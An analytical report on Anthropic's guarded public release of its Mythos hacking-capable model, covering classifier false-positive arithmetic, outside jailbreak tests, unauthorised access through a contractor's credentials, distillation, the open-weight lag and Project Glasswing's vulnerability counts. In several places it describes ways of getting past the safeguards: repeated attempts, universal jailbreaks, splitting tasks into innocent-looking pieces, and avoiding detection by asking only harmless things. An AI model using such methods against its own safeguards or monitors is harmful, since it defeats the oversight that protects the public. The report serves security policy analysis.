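| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
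| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second category includes the daily work of penetration testers. Anthropic accepts that this work is legitimate, but Fable 5 blocks it for everyone because a request alone can't prove that its purpose is legitimate.

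Many of the blocks in the third category are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as a "safety margin" in which the classifiers block probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones slip past. A trick that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only low-risk work. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

It blocked biology even more broadly, sending most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic had found that Mythos-class models were better than software built for proteins at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The viruses in that test deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Other classifiers look for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers and for work on building frontier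 AI models.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical case, a developer receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

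| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Answered | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under 2% of the blocked requests come from attackers. To raise that share to half, the classifier would have to block only about one in a thousand legitimate requests while still catching 95% of malicious ones.

A larger safety margin makes the ratio worse. If the developer catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones, it stops 40 more malicious requests and blocks 49,950 more legitimate ones, or about 1,250 for each additional malicious request stopped. That could still be worthwhile, because a wrongly blocked user still gets a somewhat worse answer from Opus 4.8, while a single successful attack might shut down a hospital. The developer can tolerate more mistakes when a weaker model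 answers blocked requests than when they are refused outright.

The 5% that slip through could be a bigger problem than it looks in the table, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, 14 attempts give about a 51% chance of at least one success. This is one reason Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and looks for attacks spread across many requests. But an attack that needs three separate requests to all get through would succeed only once in 8,000 tries. Attackers therefore want a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every request, so that the requests no longer succeed or fail independently.

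### Complaints and falling block rates

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5 involved a block. The rate varies widely between users, because most people never ask about hacking or viruses, while a biologist might ask about viruses all day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passed a broad, sometimes comically broad, range of biology questions to Opus 4.8.

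Users also objected that Fable 5 originally restricted frontier AI development without telling them. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model. In an apology quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that a visible safeguard is easier to get around, so keeping it effective would mean more false alarms for a while.

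Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, which led to a US government order that took the model offline until July. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped this technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards in steps, letting the public search for flaws in source code first with Claude Opus 5 and then, in September, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that defenders usually have the source code of their software, while attackers more often have only the compiled program, the form a computer runs. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. It raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 did.

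Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Yet the system card describes the biological safeguards as the same ones Fable 5 had. Both statements can be true if the classifier had become better at letting through questions that Anthropic never meant it to block.

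Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the September and November figures for biology measured the same thing, 100 biology blocks under Fable 5 would have fallen to 15 under Fable 5.1 and 9 under Fable 5.2.

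These figures all come from Anthropic, and they are weak evidence about security. In the invented example, if the classifier let every attacker through, blocks would fall by less than 2%. A 60% fall therefore means that many more legitimate requests get through, and it would be almost the same size whether the classifier had become better or worse at catching attackers. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's needs separate evidence.

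### Outside tests

Several outside groups tried to break Fable 5's safeguards against hacking before its launch. The results come from Anthropic's system card, which quotes the UK AI Security Institute's report.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, several steps of some attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
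| Public contest run with Gray Swan, a security-testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simple task |
| Private contest run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 attempts | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an older method to the launch version | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |

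The contest results are less reassuring than they sound because participants could not do two things that a real attacker can: use the API, which allows highly automated attacks, and return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could start again after a block and split a task into innocent-looking pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

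The institute's findings deserve the most weight because it tested the final safeguards and does not sell the model. It got past the safeguards on single questions within hours, but they held up much better on longer tasks, which are closer to real attacks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5, and it cautioned that the time it had taken did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

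Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. It planned to find and close any serious gap before criminals could use it widely. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam said in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* that a claim of resistance describes one moment, and that attackers keep working afterwards.

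The Amazon finding was the first public test of this plan. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, so the method had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the US government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level, the highest on a five-level scale it drafted with partners. Three outside groups, including the UK institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, but the claim that its safeguards are equally robust comes from Anthropic.

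### OpenAI's separate cyber model

OpenAI also pairs a public model, GPT-6 Astra, with a more permissive one for vetted customers, GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber has had extra training, unlike Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

Someone who gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards has Mythos 5, but getting past Astra's safeguards doesn't provide whatever GPT-6 Cyber learned in its extra training. The protection this gives the public is limited, because OpenAI rated Astra itself Critical for hacking. Anthropic's method also has practical advantages, since the company has only one model to train and can restore an ability to a vetted user by turning off a classifier.

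The two cyber versions are hard to compare. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a test called CyScenarioBench, but each company used its own set of tasks.

### What the public gains and what it risks

The split gives most users nearly everything the model can do. On a set of scientific research tasks for which Anthropic published both scores, Fable 5.2 got 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 got 75.3%. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Restricting the whole model would have denied the public this help to block requests that most people never make.

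People in computer security disagreed about the release. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, who called the guardrails an admission that developers do not fully trust their own models. He expected attackers to target the model's underlying ability. Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 thought that Fable would become "the everyday workhorse" and Mythos the specialist's tool. He wanted Anthropic to keep giving vetted defenders the unguarded version, since the public one blocks much of what they need.

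Rubin is right that the model still has the dangerous ability. Under the April arrangement, an attacker had to steal or misuse an approved account to reach it. Now anyone with an ordinary account can try to get past the classifiers, as often as Anthropic's monitoring allows, so the public release is safe only if the classifiers and monitoring work.

### What changed between 2 and 9 June

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it announced that its safeguards were robust enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed that the company took less than three months to go from finding no safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version.

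Anthropic can't have built the safeguards in that week. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, and by 5 June the public contest had collected about 100,000 attempts against a similar system. Trajectory Labs' five days of work on the launch version suggest that this version existed by about 4 June. More test results arrived during the week, but the institute's were still incomplete on the day of release.

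The standard seems to have changed more than the technology. On 2 June, Anthropic said the challenge was to make safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without stopping defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. For hacking and biology, the public mostly got Opus 4.8 instead. The two statements are therefore consistent if read narrowly, because on 9 June Anthropic offered the public the rest of the model but not Mythos-level hacking.

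Commercial pressure may also have affected the timing, since Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5. The company has never directly explained why it changed its position. The later versions address the precision problem it named on 2 June, and Fable 5.1 restored public access to one of the withheld abilities, searching source code for flaws.

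## How long a restriction holds: leaks, rival models and open weights

Anthropic chose to end part of its restriction when it released Fable 5. A restriction can also end against the developer's wishes if an outsider gains access to the model, a rival builds one as good, or someone publishes the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. OpenAI matched it on one test within a month, but may have taken up to five months to match it on another. In mid-2026, open-weight models were an estimated four to seven months behind the best closed models, but that estimate comes from comparisons with models older than Mythos Preview.

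### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

According to the story, which the technology news site Slashdot quoted at length, the forum was a channel on the chat service Discord. Its members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly by running bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left exposed. One person in the group worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. The group still needed the new model's online address, which it guessed from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew the format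 from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers who stole from Mercor had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised. A weakness in another developer's tool, used by a separate company, therefore helped strangers find Anthropic's most closely guarded model.

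Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group wanted to play with new models and had no wish to do damage. According to the source, the group asked for things like simple websites and avoided anything to do with hacking, so that Anthropic would not notice. No one else has vouched for this good behaviour. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, had so far found no breach beyond the systems of one outside vendor.

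A server can check whether each user is approved for a particular model, so guessing a restricted model's address should not be enough to use it. In this case, the contractor's existing permissions apparently gave access to Mythos Preview as well. Monitoring for dangerous requests is also a poor way to catch an intruder who makes harmless ones, such as asking for websites.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the leak did not surprise David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security. He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and said that each person added made a leak more likely. That is true in general, but this leak came through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and not, as far as anyone has reported, through a partner in Project Glasswing. The unauthorized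 users could have got in the same way if Anthropic had given the model to no partners but kept the same contractors.

Each partner adds to this risk because outsiders could get in through its staff, its suppliers or a stolen laptop. If each organisation had a 1 in 500 chance per month of letting an outsider in, the first breach would come after an average of ten months with 50 organisations and two and a half months with 200. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 after June. Many partners also use the same software and contractors, so one compromised tool could expose several at once.

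Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, though a foreign intelligence service could certainly recruit a contractor. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) instead reported a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. If so, the group got past the safeguards on the public model rather than the vetting of Mythos users. Nolan adds that nobody had explained what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks.

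### Stolen weights and copied answers

Anthropic can shut out an intruder who uses the model over a network, but it could not stop someone who stole the weights from using them, just as Meta could not get LLaMA back after it leaked.

In October 2026, researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach the weights or source code, that its monitoring caught part of the intrusion before Cathedral contacted it, and that it closed the route within the day. The incident shows that outsiders could get into Anthropic's office systems, which falls short of copying a model, though a spy who did copy one would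 have no reason to report it.

Vetting users does little against this kind of theft, because the thief attacks the developer instead. The guarded public version may make theft easier. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platforms, so the weights probably have to be in more data centres than if only a few hundred organisations used them.

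A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards, Help Net Security reports. The company also says the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. At those rates, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to gather the same amount.

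A restricted model is harder to distil because fewer people can query it. Fable's classifiers also help, because a distiller who asks for exploits gets only a weaker model's answers. However, Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it was good at reasoning about code and working independently. Anthropic has no reason to block Fable's answers to ordinary programming problems, so a distiller could collect them, and a model trained on them might gain some of the hacking ability.

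### OpenAI's GPT-5.5

OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview without needing a leak or theft. Its GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one developer's models. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April 2026, so by this measure Anthropic's lead lasted less than a month.

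Tests of exploit-building show a larger gap. CAISI's ExploitBench scores were 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, about 71% as high. Mosk cites an academic test built from 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, about 76% as many.

Once two models have both reached the last step of the simulated attack, they can be compared only by how often they reach it. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, which is too few for a fine comparison, because a model that finishes three times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. ExploitBench measures the share of attack goals a model achieves, and neither model was near the maximum, so the better one could still score higher.

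The tests also measure different skills. A model has to plan and keep going through 32 steps to take over a simulated network, and it may manage this without being exceptional at any one of them. ExploitBench focuses on building exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out from the start.

Measuring Anthropic's lead on ExploitBench in months requires knowing when a rival first reached 57.2. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, five months after the Mythos announcement, and reported a score of 100%. Some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. An earlier OpenAI model may also have passed 57.2, so five months is best read as an upper limit on the lead.

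In June, a US administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, Nolan reports. This claim fits the results of the exploit-building tests better than those of the simulated attack. But the official had a reason to stress the difference, because they were explaining why the government had acted against only Anthropic's models.

A rival can match a restricted model's abilities without giving them to attackers. OpenAI also blocked high-risk hacking requests to the public version of GPT-5.5. While both companies kept their safeguards in place, an attacker had to get past one set or the other. Each additional capable developer gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and they need to get past only the weakest.

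### The open-weight lag

If a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the restriction no longer limits who can use such a model. The best evidence on how soon this might happen is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that did equally well.

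It used 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2026 | April 2026 |
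| Result on the short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Result on the 32-step attack | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one long run at the attack | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had estimated 5 to 7 months in early June (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the general gap between open and closed models at a similar 4 to 8 months.

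Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open models were also cheap. An attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker who can target many companies does not need a high success rate.

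AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. It trusts the results from the simulated networks less than those from the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled, and AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

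A bigger problem is that the closed models in the comparison came out between September 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump those two made. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Mosk reports that CAISI gave it 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

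If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of equal capability would appear between August and November 2026. The 2025 lag would put the date between October 2026 and February 2027. Either range could be wrong by many months, because a lag measured during steady progress is a poor guide to how long others need to copy a sudden advance. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another open-weight model, once its developer published the weights at the end of July.

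### Anthropic's forecast of 2 June

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, they would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, about 8 to 14 months after the first Mythos announcement. Anthropic was expecting a longer lead over other companies than AISI's figures for open-weight models would suggest.

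OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic forecast. GPT-5.5 had already completed the UK's simulated attack when Anthropic made the forecast, and Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench three months later. But the forecast was about "many" companies, and OpenAI is only one. Google has also restricted a model, though that doesn't show how capable the model is. The Chinese developers' best open-weight model was far behind on exploits in June. The period Anthropic named had only just begun by early December, so it is too soon to judge the forecast for most companies.

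The prediction will also be hard to judge later, because Anthropic did not say what makes a model Mythos-class. A model could qualify by finishing the simulated attack but fall short on its ExploitBench score. The warning about safeguards is even harder to prove wrong, since it only describes what companies could do.

Anthropic's own models have improved in the meantime. Help Net Security reports a test from November in which models had to find 1,829 publicly known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. A company that reaches Mythos Preview's level in 2027 will be well behind the models vetted defenders can use by then.

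### Whether a few months are worth having

The case for giving defenders access first rests on the expectation that attackers will catch up. The benefit comes from the flaws that defenders fix before then, so the restriction has to last long enough for that work. After the Discord story, Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the incident raised questions about whether a limited rollout works. Some critics go further and infer that a restriction is pointless if it is bound to fail, but this inference depends on the idea that a restriction must last forever to do any good.

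AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". Its range of 4 to 7 months includes the 168 days, or about five and a half months, that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best window. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because their calculation assumes that attackers get nothing new until the window closes, whereas real attackers could try to jailbreak GPT-5.5 from the spring and Fable 5 from June.

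The best reason to think a head start of a few months can be enough is that any given model finds only a limited number of flaws in a program. Once defenders have used Mythos Preview to find and fix most of the flaws it can find in a browser, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find little there. Mozilla's experience partly supports this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the rate of discovery achieved with Mythos 5.1. A head start with one model therefore protects against attackers who get an equally good model, but much less against those who get a better one. Defenders need early access to each new generation, so developers have to repeat the short delay with each release.

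Mozilla is also unusually well placed, with full-time engineers and a browser that updates itself. Elsewhere, defenders used the first months mainly to find flaws. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them. Its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month of the launch, and most were still undisclosed, according to Mosk. The critics will be right about any flaws that are still unpatched when attackers get a comparable model, because the attackers will be able to find them too.

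The critics have a stronger point about leaks. Unlike a public release of weights, a leak can end the delay in secret. For two weeks in April, Anthropic's partners had good reason to believe that only approved users had Mythos Preview, and they might have believed it for much longer if someone hadn't talked to Bloomberg. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they were still ahead of the Discord group, but by far less than they thought.

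A secret leak endangers some organisations more than others, however. A small group with a stolen login can attack only so many targets, and each attack increases the chance that Anthropic will notice and cut it off, so the group will probably choose a few valuable ones. For most organisations, the head start still lasts until criminals in general can get a comparable model. A defence ministry or a large bank would be wiser to plan as if it had no head start.

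## What Project Glasswing changed in software security

The organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find flaws much faster than before, and the largest software companies among them have since disclosed several times as many as they used to. Fixing these flaws has gone more slowly, especially in open-source projects. Nobody has yet shown that attackers are doing less damage.

### What the partners counted

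On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

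Anthropic also reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Mozilla's earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had found fewer than a tenth as many. The figure of 271 is more informative than most of the others because it covers fixes as well as discoveries. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less exact, since Mozilla searched different versions of the browser and may have put more effort into the later search.

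By October the total was much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. About a quarter, or more than 33,000, had so far received a high or critical rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. If the survey mainly covered the model's heaviest users, scaling up their results would exaggerate the total.

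The 129,000 figure counts verified vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody has confirmed to be real. It includes flaws that the partners would have found anyway, with older tools or by hand. It doesn't measure how many of the flaws the partners fixed or how many customers installed the fixes.

Far fewer flaws have appeared in public records. In Mosk's data, thirteen large companies and foundations in Project Glasswing disclosed about 9,000 flaws of all severities between April and September. The survey may have covered other organisations and did cover slightly different months, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

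Much of it has innocent explanations. A company that runs software only on its own servers can fix a flaw without announcing it, because no customer has to install anything. Cloudflare had found its 2,000 bugs by 22 May, but Mosk's data includes no disclosed Cloudflare flaws for April or May, and only about one a month from June to September. Other flaws are still secret because nobody has finished patching them. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 are in this more worrying group.

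### Open-source projects and the shortage of reviewers

Anthropic publishes more detail about the open-source software it scans itself. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 possible flaws. Before Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, someone at Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report.

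Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the possible flaws as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but that only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it.

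By that date, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and that its count probably left out some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. But it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

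In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a veteran writer on computer security, called the project a fantastic PR move, found something fishy in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The government tests described earlier show that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits, but they are weaker evidence of how well it finds flaws.

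Anthropic has since released more details in a public ledger that lists individual flaws and their status. Entries that Anthropic withdraws after publication normally stay visible and are marked, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and attacks, has checked the ledger several times. In June, he counted only 27 fixed flaws (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, 2026). The table gives his later counts, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

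| | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

The 217 fixed flaws are about 0.6% of the possible flaws found by November. This percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not told them about most of the others. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws listed as reported in the ledger. The ledger also seems to undercount fixes. In late August, Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, when the ledger listed 202. Even 421 would have been less than a fifth of those reported. All these figures concern open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, so they are poor evidence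 about partners such as Microsoft, whose engineers can patch their own products.

Between the two updates, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. This trend is harder to excuse than the percentage. By November the 90-day period had ended for everything reported before August, so the explanation Anthropic gave in May no longer applies to those flaws.

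Delay also wastes work. As of the late-August update, maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. The longer a flaw goes unreviewed, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find it.

Maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. Of the flaws that both had rated by late August, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, outside experts had agreed with the model's exact rating in most of the reports they checked for Anthropic, but maintainers often know things those experts don't, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Daniel Stenberg of curl, who had praised the new AI-assisted bug reports in the spring, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.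 One project is a small sample, but these results are far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic claims for its checked findings.

Anthropic acknowledged in October that it did not have enough people to check its discoveries. It had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It therefore launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. Projects with paid staff may well prefer this to waiting, but volunteers have to use their free time for checking, the most tedious part of the job, which Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise do.

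Anthropic has also offered more help with repairs. Many partners use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, and in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude but not for a maintainer's time.

Fixes come quickly when the right people have time for them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case outside Project Glasswing in which the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and merged fixes for eight reported flaws within hours. Businesses also fixed their own code quickly. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product. Garrity accepts that the discoveries are real, despite his criticism.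 In Resilient Cyber's *The bottleneck was never finding the bugs*, he says the bottleneck comes after discovery, when vendors and maintainers have to repair their software.

### How Mosk measured the effect of access

Counts from partners and critics can't show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. Mosk tried to find out by comparing firms that had the model with firms that did not. He took flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international catalogue of disclosed flaws, and added those that appear only in China's national database. This gave him 177,104 vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026. He matched them to the companies whose products they affect and used the US government's and VulnCheck's catalogues of known attacks to see which ones attackers had exploited.

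The group with access is the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could join later and distort the comparison. The terms also bar Russian firms, but only nine had a usable record, with ten flaws in total in the main period, and adding them did not change the results.

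Mosk compares growth rates. If firms with access tripled their disclosures while firms without it increased theirs by half, he would attribute a doubling to access, since 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. His regression makes this comparison month by month, from October 2025 to September 2026:

*log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Accessᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*

Here N is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products that became public in month t. α is the firm's usual level, δ is whatever affected all firms that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Access is 1 if the firm had joined Project Glasswing by that month and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access. Logarithms turn growth rates into differences that the regression can add up. Mosk adds 1 to N because many firms have months with no disclosures, and zero has no logarithm.

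He estimated β at 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of roughly 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). The firms with access averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch. Adding the 1 gives 30, and 119% of that is about 36 additional disclosures per firm per month.

The actual increase was larger, from 29 to about 116. Part of the difference is growth that Chinese firms shared. The regression also gives growth at small and large firms equal weight, and the increase was mostly at the largest firms. Microsoft and Google together accounted for two-thirds of the group's disclosures from June to September, while the Linux Foundation had hardly more than before the launch. A second method that gives more weight to large firms estimates that the effect was about a tripling.

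### What the additional flaws were like

Mosk found no sign that companies had raised their disclosure counts by reporting trivial bugs. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, meaning those more damaging than the median, rose by about 150%, or 23 per firm per month. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password or a victim's help roughly doubled.

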